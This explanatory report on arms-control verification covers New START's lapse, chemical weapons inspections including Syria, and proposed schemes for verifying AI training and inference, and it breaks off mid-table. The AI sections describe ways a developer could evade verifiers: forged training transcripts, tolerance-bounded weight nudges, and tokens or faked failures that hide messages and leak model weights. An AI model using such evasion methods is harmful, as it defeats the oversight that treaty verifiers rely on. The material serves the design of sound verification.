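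Each country now had to rely on its own intelligence. *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report on the website of the radio station WHEE, says that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said the United States could tell by its own means whether Russia was breaking its promises. Her claim is more convincing for missiles and bombers than for warheads. The State Department told Congress that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, and that it could not verify Russia's compliance. Inspectors had been the best source of evidence on warhead numbers.

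In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but according to a Kremlin adviser, the US government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said even a lawful extension would not have benefited the United States. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit. China refuses to join arms-control talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

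Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep to the old terms during talks, the White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Six months later there was no new agreement. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not holding talks and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

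## Random inspections, challenge inspections and managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

New START inspectors could visit only declared bases. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit declared chemical plants chosen at random, and almost any other place in a member country if another member demands it. The convention took effect in 1997, and its 193 members have renounced chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, carries out the inspections, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises it.

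A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may have equipment that could also make a nerve agent. The convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including weapons such as sarin and mustard gas and some of their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

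Most chemical factories make nothing on these lists, but some could switch to making chemicals that are. Members therefore also declare their "other chemical production facilities". A site belongs in this group if, in the previous year, it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals or one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of an organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so plants that make such chemicals are closer to being able to make a weapon.

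### Choosing which plants to inspect

Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a presentation by two OPCW officials, give the agency's budget for industry inspections that year:

| Type of site | Inspections in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 |
| Other chemical production | 169 |
| Total | 241 |

The 169 inspections of other plants were shared among 4,278 eligible sites, so an average site had about a 4 per cent chance of a visit each year, or one visit every 25 years. If ten of these sites had secretly been making a banned chemical, a purely random draw would have had about a one-in-three chance of selecting at least one of them in a year.

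The draw is random, but not every site has the same chance of selection. The treaty's rules, which appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, give three weighting factors: a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. Member states were supposed to agree later on how to take their proposals into account, but the method in use in 2015 relied only on the other two factors.

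Member states have long debated how to weight the draw (Sengupta 2018). When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, giving each the same chance, and then drew one of that country's sites. In any one draw, the only site in one country was therefore 200 times as likely to be chosen as a particular site in a country with 200. From 2008 the OPCW drew sites directly, taking account of how many each country had and what those sites made.

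The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) proposed a further revision, which the agency has used since 2012. It was meant as an interim measure, but it was still in use when the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) assessed it.

Under this method, the OPCW scores each site by multiplying five factors: the number of relevant plants raised to the power of 1.5, the scale of production, the type of product, whether the site makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and its inspection history. A site with four plants scores eight times as high as an otherwise identical site with one. The OPCW divides the sites it has never inspected into three pools, presumably by score. It draws 85 per cent of first inspections from the first pool, 10 per cent from the second and 5 per cent from the third. It freezes the data before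 the draw so that nobody can adjust the list.

In 2015 the OPCW reserved 135 of the 169 inspections for sites it had never visited and 34 for repeat visits. This spreads inspections widely, but an operator who has just had an inspection can infer that another is unlikely soon. If the OPCW had already visited half of the 4,278 sites, a site in that half would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of another visit that year, compared with 6.3 per cent for a site in the other half.

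The treaty also limits how many of these inspections a country must accept each year. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production sites count together, and so do their inspections. A country that declares 200 sites, for example, must accept at most 13 inspections a year (three plus ten). The OPCW's budget would usually cover fewer, since 4 per cent of 200 sites is eight.

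| Declared sites | Maximum inspections a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Countries with large chemical industries benefit most from this cap. A single plant making a banned chemical would be ten times as likely to be inspected in a country with 20 sites as in one with 1,000, if both received the maximum number of inspections. But a country gains less by leaving sites off its list than it did under the conventional forces treaty. Leaving out 100 of 300 sites would lower the cap from 18 inspections to 13, and a country with 1,000 sites could leave out 600 without lowering it at all.

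The inspections are fairly light. The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice, and inspectors stay for no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but need the host's consent to send them to an outside laboratory. They can see records only if the host agrees that this would help. Five days' notice is long enough to clean a production line, although traces can survive cleaning.

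### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

A government that wanted to make nerve agent would have good reason not to do so at a declared plant. The treaty's negotiators therefore spent much of the 1980s discussing inspections of undeclared sites. In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors visit suspect sites anywhere and at any time, and given governments no right to refuse.

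Critics suspected that some U.S. officials supported the proposal because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, and at first it did. The Soviet Union objected that the draft covered only places a government owned or controlled, which included almost every Soviet factory but few American ones. In 1986 the United States changed the draft to cover private companies too.

In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that the Soviet Union would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. American officials now had to take seriously the idea of foreign inspectors at their own most secret sites, where contractors were developing non-chemical weapons. Government lawyers also worried about the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. In July 1991 the United States retreated from its earlier position and proposed giving the host country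 more time and letting it withhold full access if it offered other ways to answer the accusation.

Chemical companies generally supported a ban on chemical weapons but feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A knowledgeable inspector could learn a lot from a catalyst, a temperature gauge or a customer list, and might later work for a competitor.

Britain did much to show how a host could protect such secrets without defeating the inspection. From the late 1980s, it held practice inspections at its own military bases and chemical plants. Inspectors tried to find out whether the site held chemical weapons, while the hosts tried to protect unrelated secrets. The hosts could often cover or remove a secret item and still let the inspectors answer their question. Other governments ran their own trials, and the records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated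 the treaty, list a Spanish report on one from June 1992. These exercises gave the negotiators practical rules for managed access.

The negotiators also had to decide who could stop an inspection. China and some other countries wanted the Executive Council to approve each request, while the United States and its allies did not want an inspection to depend on winning a vote. Under the final text, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it.

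### A challenge inspection by the clock

The accusing state sends its request to the council and the OPCW's director-general at the same time. It must identify the site, the rule it thinks the host has broken, and the information behind its suspicion. Under Article IX of the convention, the council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

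Blocking a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the whole council, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A member that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the accuser. If neither country sits on the council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least 11 members do not vote to block it. If both do, nine of the other members are enough. The test-ban treaty's council has to vote to approve an inspection, so an absence there helps the accused.

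Preparations continue while the council considers the request. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the timetable, which for an undeclared site runs as follows:

| Hours after the team arrives in the country | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
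| 24 | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or suggests another |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host gives the team access inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The accuser proposes a perimeter around the area to be inspected. The perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it can propose a larger area, but that area must include everything the accuser requested. A much larger area could still help a guilty host, because inspectors would have more buildings to search in the same time.

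The host and the team then negotiate. If they have not agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host may take up to 36 hours to bring the team there, so the two periods add up to the 108-hour limit. The inspectors can then spend up to 84 hours on the site.

While the talks continue, the inspectors can work from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter and take samples of air, soil and waste water there. They also photograph and log the traffic leaving the site, and can inspect departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people, or private cars leaving the site.

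In a challenge inspection, a host given the minimum notice can have up to 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors inside, the same as the minimum notice for an ordinary plant. The main difference is that someone watches the exits for much of that time. But nobody has to record what leaves during the first 24 hours, from 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry to 12 hours after. The host may then keep the record itself for another day, until the inspectors reach the site.

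A few lorries could remove a small stock of shells unnoticed in those first 24 hours, unless a satellite happened to photograph them. Removing every trace of production would be harder. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, mentions a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas residues in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it.

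The timetable is shorter at declared weapons sites and certain declared plants that handle the listed chemicals. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these locations the briefing before inspectors enter may last no more than three hours.

The accusing state can send an observer, but none of its citizens may serve on the inspection team. The host may turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal. The inspectors report the facts and how well the host cooperated. The council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its rights. If the accuser did, the council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

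### What the host can hide

Inside the perimeter, the host and the inspectors negotiate over each place that the inspectors want to see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. According to the treaty's list of examples, it may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
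- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the three schedules, or what is left when those chemicals break down
- ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into part of the site

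Letting inspectors choose some of the rooms they enter is a form of sampling. Suppose a sensitive building has 50 rooms and the inspectors may open ten. If weapons work takes place in five rooms, the inspectors have a 69 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If it takes place in only one, the chance is 20 per cent. Letting inspectors choose does little to detect violations if the host has had time to move the evidence elsewhere.

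Restricting the chemical analysis protects a company's recipes because the instrument can report a match with a listed chemical without showing what else is in the sample. However, the lists can be out of date. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but the first Novichok nerve agents were not on Schedule 1 until 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Chlorine, which has many industrial uses, is not on the schedules.

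Logging off a site's computers usually hides little from a chemical inspector, because most of the physical evidence is in tanks, pipes and drains, but it would hide much more from an inspector of AI training, whose evidence is on the computers.

A host that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden item is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. If it keeps them out of a place altogether, it must try to answer their question by other means. It may not use managed access to conceal a violation.

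This duty distinguishes managed access from a right of refusal, but the inspected state can make "every reasonable effort" and still leave the inspectors unconvinced. The inspectors cannot remove covers themselves, so they can only report what they were unable to see and leave the council to decide what it means.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, at the urging of Russia, which wanted to head off American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last of them had left the country for destruction by June 2014. Its declaration listed 26 locations, but the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). If that is right, inspectors who checked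 every declared location would have seen only about a fifth of the total.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syria about gaps in its declaration. The team compared documents, interviewed officials and took samples. Syria amended its declaration several times, and in October 2014 the United Nations said Syria had disclosed four more facilities. But Syria continued to deny other findings. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a site that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons. The OPCW concluded from samples and other evidence that people there had made nerve agent or loaded it into weapons.

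Meanwhile the attacks continued. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun, and a year later a chlorine attack killed about 43 in Douma. Greengarden points out that either Syria's declaration was incomplete or Syria had made or obtained more weapons after joining. Either would have broken the convention. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any country. In 2023 the OPCW still could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete.

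The OPCW gained much better access after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. It has kept staff in Syria continuously since November 2025, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* says Syria counted more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. In June the new government corrected Syria's declaration by adding a production site, two storage sites and some munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

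Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. In August the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs were empty, so their destruction is better evidence of the new government's cooperation than of how much nerve agent remains. By September 2026, 19 of the 26 questions that the assessment team had raised about Syria's declaration were still open.

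According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior told the agency's members in November 2026 that a team had identified equipment early that month that Syria had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Syria's foreign minister has said that landmines, damaged sites and missing records are slowing the search. Even a willing government may therefore be unable to declare everything its predecessor hid.

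The assessment team established that Syria's original declaration was wrong and kept a record of what remained unexplained. But in ten years of questioning Syria under Assad, it did not get the access that the OPCW gained within 18 months of his fall.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection in Syria or anywhere else, although several have accused others of breaking the convention. In 2000 the United States said that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

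Fear of retaliation may be one reason no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The convention sets no quota for these inspections, so the accused country could respond by demanding one at a sensitive American or Russian base. Greengarden expects the council to block a request made purely out of revenge, and suggests that several countries could make the original request together so that none is singled out. But the voting rule makes a vengeful request as hard to block as a genuine one. Syria would have needed only about 11 members to abstain, stay away or support its request. Managed access reduces the harm a retaliatory inspection could do, but doesn't remove the cost and embarrassment. Fear of retaliation could explain the caution of countries with many military secrets, but not why members with few secrets have never requested an inspection either.

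Accusers may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose an accuser is 80 per cent sure that a country is cheating, and an inspection would find proof of any cheating half the time. After an inspection that found nothing, the accuser should still be 67 per cent sure. But the accused country would present the result as proof of its innocence, and many governments might agree.

Something similar happened at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. In 2016 the OPCW's council ordered inspections there twice a year, and the first two found no sign of a violation. The United States, Britain and France still bombed Barzah in April 2018, calling it part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The clean results gave critics of the strike a strong argument. An accusing state therefore seems right to fear an inconclusive result, especially if it does not know exactly which building to search.

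A request for a challenge inspection can also expose intelligence, because the accuser must give "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical weapons, suggested that this was why the United States never requested an inspection in Iran. Greengarden argues that it should not have mattered in Syria, where thousands of public videos showed the effects of chemical attacks. But a request has to name a place to inspect, and videos of victims seldom show where the weapons came from, so an accuser might still have needed secret intelligence to choose the site. By the time of the strike on Barzah, the three governments had already publicly identified a place they suspected, so the need to keep its location secret could no longer explain why they had not requested an inspection.

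Members have easier alternatives, and this explains more of the record. A member can ask another for an explanation, directly or through the council, and should receive an answer within ten days. Trapp (2019), a former OPCW official who advised the treaty's negotiators, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that informal questions, technical help and council decisions with specific targets resolved a range of problems. Trapp thinks these methods worked well until the attacks in Syria divided the members.

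Members disagree about whether they must try such methods first. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state may request a challenge inspection only after it has exhausted consultation. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty text supports its view. Article IX says that members "should, whenever possible" begin with consultation, without prejudice to their right to an inspection. The negotiators deliberately weakened this wording from an earlier draft, which said that members "shall make every effort" to consult first.

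Other inspections also made a challenge inspection in Syria look less necessary. A UN Security Council resolution of September 2013 had already required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site. A challenge inspection would have given them little new legal authority, and Assad could have obstructed it as he did the others.

A challenge inspection would still have set a firm timetable. Syria learned of the first Barzah inspection in January 2017, postponed it on security grounds and let inspectors in more than five weeks later, though they did not see every area. Under a challenge inspection, Syria would have had to grant access within days, while inspectors watched the exits and an observer from the accusing state followed their work. Refusing would have clearly violated the Convention, but the most likely consequence was a referral to the UN Security Council, where Russia was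 already using its veto to protect Syria.

The longer members leave the procedure unused, the harder it may become to use. Tucker warned in the early 2000s that the first request would become more politically charged over time and that other governments would expect ever stronger evidence from the accuser. The threat of an inspection did not deter Syria. It may have deterred some other violations, but nobody can observe a weapons programme that a government decided not to start.

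Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, so a government must make the accusation in its own name. The OPCW's director-general can raise unresolved doubts with the council but cannot request an inspection on suspicion, as the head of the IAEA can.

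## Sampled re-execution of declared AI training runs

No agreement in force provides for checking AI training by rerunning samples of it, and researchers have only proposed designs for doing so. Shavit (2023) set out the original design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind described in 2022.) An inspector walking through a data centre cannot tell whether the machines are training a permitted model or a forbidden one, because the difference lies in the code and data, which developers guard closely. Shavit therefore looked for a way to establish what a chip had been doing weeks earlier without giving inspectors the developer's files.

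### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights across multiple chips. Because every training step changes the weights, their values at any moment depend on the whole history of the run. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage, and calculates a hash of them.

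A hash is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the code, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the code or find another file with the same code. A developer can therefore commit to a record by handing over its hash, without showing the record itself. The chip stores each hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the snapshots came at fixed times, a developer could load innocent weights just before each one.

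The developer also keeps a training transcript for each run, containing the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. At first, the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. When inspectors find a snapshot on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript of the training that led to it. This applies to small runs too, because inspectors cannot tell from one piece of a model how large the model was or how long it had been training.

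Inspectors choose chips at random. They check that each chip's serial number matches the one they drew, as New START inspectors did with missiles, which also shows that the developer has not secretly sold the chip. They also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks leave physical damage. If the developer does not want inspectors in its data centre, it can remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

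### How many chips to inspect

To expose a forbidden run, inspectors need to find only one of the chips that took part in it. Shavit gives the number of chips, s, that they must sample in each inspection period:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × Tm/T

where q = H/(a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Amount of computing the run does beyond the legal limit | Varies |
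| a | Computing one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for an Nvidia H100 |
| C | Number of chips in the pool | 1,000 to 10 million |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| Tm | Length of an inspection period in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the H100 is a widely used AI chip. H/(a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the work in T days, and dividing it by C gives their share of the pool. The bracketed term after it is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95 per cent over 30 days. So q is the chance that inspecting one randomly chosen chip reveals the run. The logarithms convert q into the number of draws needed, and Tm/T spreads those draws over the inspection periods the run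 spans.

The usual detection formula applies, with chips as the items on the list. A single forbidden run leaves traces on hundreds or thousands of them. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more chances to find those chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips in this way raises the developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent.

Shavit's main example is a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching it with 90 per cent probability takes about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work requires 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

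Companies have since installed many more chips and trained larger models. Suppose that there are now 20 million chips as fast as an H100 and that the run of concern uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year. Both figures are round assumptions, not measurements. The run would need at least 15,855 chips, or 0.08 per cent of the total, and catching it would take about 3,060 checks a year. Smaller runs take far more:

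| Computing beyond the limit | Chips needed for a year | Checks a year for 90% | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,855 | 3,060 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,171 | 15,300 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 1.5 million | 1,530 |

Chip inspection requires few checks only if the agreement is limited to the largest training runs. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing, so a verifier would have to make more checks over time to keep catching models of the same ability.

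The figures also depend on what H measures. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. If the legal limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3,060 checks would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. For inspectors to have the same chance of catching a run by the time it reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would have to be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they would need about 6,100 checks.

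Shavit also assumes that the cheater gets the full theoretical speed out of every chip, which makes the estimate too high. If real training reached 40 per cent of that speed, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and the number of checks would fall from 3,060 to about 1,220.

C has to include the chips of every company that might take part. Otherwise a government could tell ten firms to lend a few chips each to a shared run, and an inspection of any one firm would probably miss it. The formula also assumes that the verifier samples from a complete list of chips, so it does not cover undeclared chips.

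### Rerunning part of a training run

Once inspectors have a snapshot, they need to know whether the developer's account of it is true. A developer might claim that the weights were only the random numbers that training starts from. Repeating the whole run would settle the question but would take as much computation as the original.

Shavit adapts a cheaper method that Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to prove who had trained a model. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, it repeats the recorded training steps on the recorded data and compares the result, W′, with the later checkpoint, W. The segment passes if the two sets of weights are close enough:

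distance between W and W′ < ε

where ε is the tolerance.

If 50 segments of a 1,000-segment transcript are false, rerunning 59 segments chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, using about 6 per cent of the original run's computation. If only one segment is false, the same chance requires 950 reruns. A forger would therefore try to confine the falsification to one segment, for instance by taking the true record of a permitted run and adding a single impossible jump to the forbidden weights. The verifier could respond by first rerunning any segment in which the weights change unusually fast.

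Other researchers have since published forgeries that pass the original test. Shavit's version is harder to secure because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the real transcript, which a thief claiming to own someone else's model lacks, and because a government might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests some partial defences but leaves a provably secure test as an open problem.

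One safeguard is to require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. This prevents a developer from reporting a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Another is to make the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which weights a snapshot will contain. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data is generated during training. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger has to finalize the transcript without knowing which tests it will face.

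### Moving the record from the chips to the cables

Shavit's snapshots are only as reliable as the chips that record them. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. A government might also suspect that a rival's chipmaker had added a way to switch off the recording.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks, which helps to show which parts of it depend on the chips. For declared computing, the tasks are to confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared process (1A) and that they have the required properties, such as a particular result on a safety test (1B). For undeclared computing, the tasks are to account for known data centres (2A) and to rule out hidden ones (2B).

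Partial re-execution serves 1A, and the verifier can use the confirmed transcript for 1B. Snapshots also serve 2A, since a sampled chip can expose a run that the developer never declared. Other equipment could serve 2A too. Power meters, for example, could help a verifier estimate how much computing a data centre did and compare it with the total the developer declared. Baker and colleagues list such sensors and devices that record network traffic as alternatives to relying on the chips. Some versions of both could be added to existing data centres.

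The most detailed plan for using network traffic is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Cankaya advises against trying to build an AI chip that two rival governments could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any component, and that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. In arms control, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

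Cankaya would instead put network taps, devices that copy passing data, on the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the outside world. The taps would hash everything that entered or left the group and send the verifier only the hashes, while the developer kept the data. Cankaya wants the equipment to be ready within weeks or months of an agreement and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

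The developer would have good reason to fear that a tap built for the verifier was also spying on it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* with optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that divide a beam of light between two fibres. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the developer a copy of the signal that the verifier receives. The developer then recalculates the hashes from its own data and can see whether the tap has sent anything else.

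A rigged tap could still leak secrets by slightly varying the timing of its signals. The developer therefore places its own device on the cable to receive the hashes and send them on at regular intervals. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered them. Each side relies on its own electronics, but the only parts that both have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can examine under a microscope.

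### One record from capture to audit

Cankaya follows a single request to a chatbot through the system, although the same system could also replay training steps:

1. The request reaches the chips through the tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes the passing data in small groups, without identifying what they contain.
3. The hashes travel over the split fibre to both sides. Each side notes when they arrive, because a time written by the tap could contain a hidden message.
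4. The developer recalculates the hashes, stores the data and writes an index entry stating which hashes belong to the request.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends an audit request for them.
6. The developer loads the matching data and the technical details of the original computation into an isolated computer system inside its own facility. Each side's computers there confirm that the data give the hashes recorded earlier.
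7. The computers run the model on the request again, compare the new answer with the recorded one, and check whether the agreement allowed this use of this model.
8. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, the system releases a minimal result, which might be no more than a list of the hashes that passed.

The machine that repeats the calculation in step 7 never receives the recorded answer, so a tampered machine cannot simply return the answer the verifier expects. The verifier never sees the user's request, the model's answer or the weights. Because the old hashes bind the developer, the verifier can recheck the same records years later with better tests, if the agreement requires the developer to keep the data that long.

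For training, the record would be a stretch of the run, with the data that went in and the checkpoint that came out. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround the entire training cluster, or sit on its much faster internal cables and probably record only random samples of the traffic.

Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all records are false, however many records there are. But a false share just below that limit could still hide a large training run. If records are spread evenly over 20 million chips, 0.1 per cent of the records represents the work of 20,000 chips, more than the 15,855 that could complete the year-long run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

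Taps on the cluster's outer cables cannot detect a hidden run that stays inside the cluster. They are meant to stop the developer from getting the results out, since a hidden run would be of little use if the finished model could never leave. But the developer might be able to smuggle the model out if the verifier accepts inexact reruns.

### Rounding errors and the tolerance

Two computers can get slightly different results from the same training step, even if no one cheats, because they round numbers and may add them in different orders. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

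AI chips keep more digits, but they add up huge quantities of numbers and do much of the work in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software, how the developer has divided the model among chips and how many examples the chips process at once. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow. This is one reason to rerun short segments from recorded checkpoints instead of a long stretch from the beginning.

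A verifier that cannot reproduce the original order of operations needs to allow a tolerance, ε, because demanding an exact match would lead it to accuse honest developers. The right value of ε depends on the equipment and on the number of steps in the segment. The developer benefits from a wide tolerance and has reason to exaggerate how much its machines' results vary, so the verifier would want to measure the variation itself.

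If the tolerance is too wide, a developer could exploit it to cheat, just as the operator of a plutonium plant could exploit measurement error. The developer could use undeclared data to push the weights slightly in a chosen direction in every segment while staying within the tolerance. Each rerun starts from the developer's own checkpoint, which already includes all the earlier pushes. Over 1,000 segments, pushes of the maximum size in the same direction could add up to 1,000 times the tolerance, while random errors of that size would largely cancel out and typically add up to only about 32 times the tolerance. Rerunning more segments would not help, because every one of them would pass. The verifier would need a tighter tolerance or a test for errors that consistently point the same way.

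Researchers have estimated how much hidden information a verifier's tolerance allows through in chatbot output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When two possible tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces, so the verifier has to accept either. A dishonest operator can then choose between them to encode a hidden message.

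Cankaya and colleagues used earlier tests on a model with 30 billion weights to estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. (A bit is a single yes-or-no choice.) A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls all the output of a fully occupied cluster. If the verifier reran nothing and the operator could choose every token freely, each token could carry about 17 bits and the same theft would take about 20 minutes. Reruns with a tolerance slow the leak greatly, but three days is still too fast for a verifier that may not audit the records for months.

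Exact reruns would close most of this gap. Cankaya proposes that developers record the details that determine the order of arithmetic operations: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The verifier could then repeat the operations in that order, on the same type of chip or with software that imitates it.

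An operator could still send some hidden signals, for example by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 failures a day, which could carry roughly 1,000 bits, a negligible amount for anyone trying to steal a model.

### What researchers have built

Several components exist, but mostly for other purposes or on a small scale:

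| Component | What exists | What is missing |
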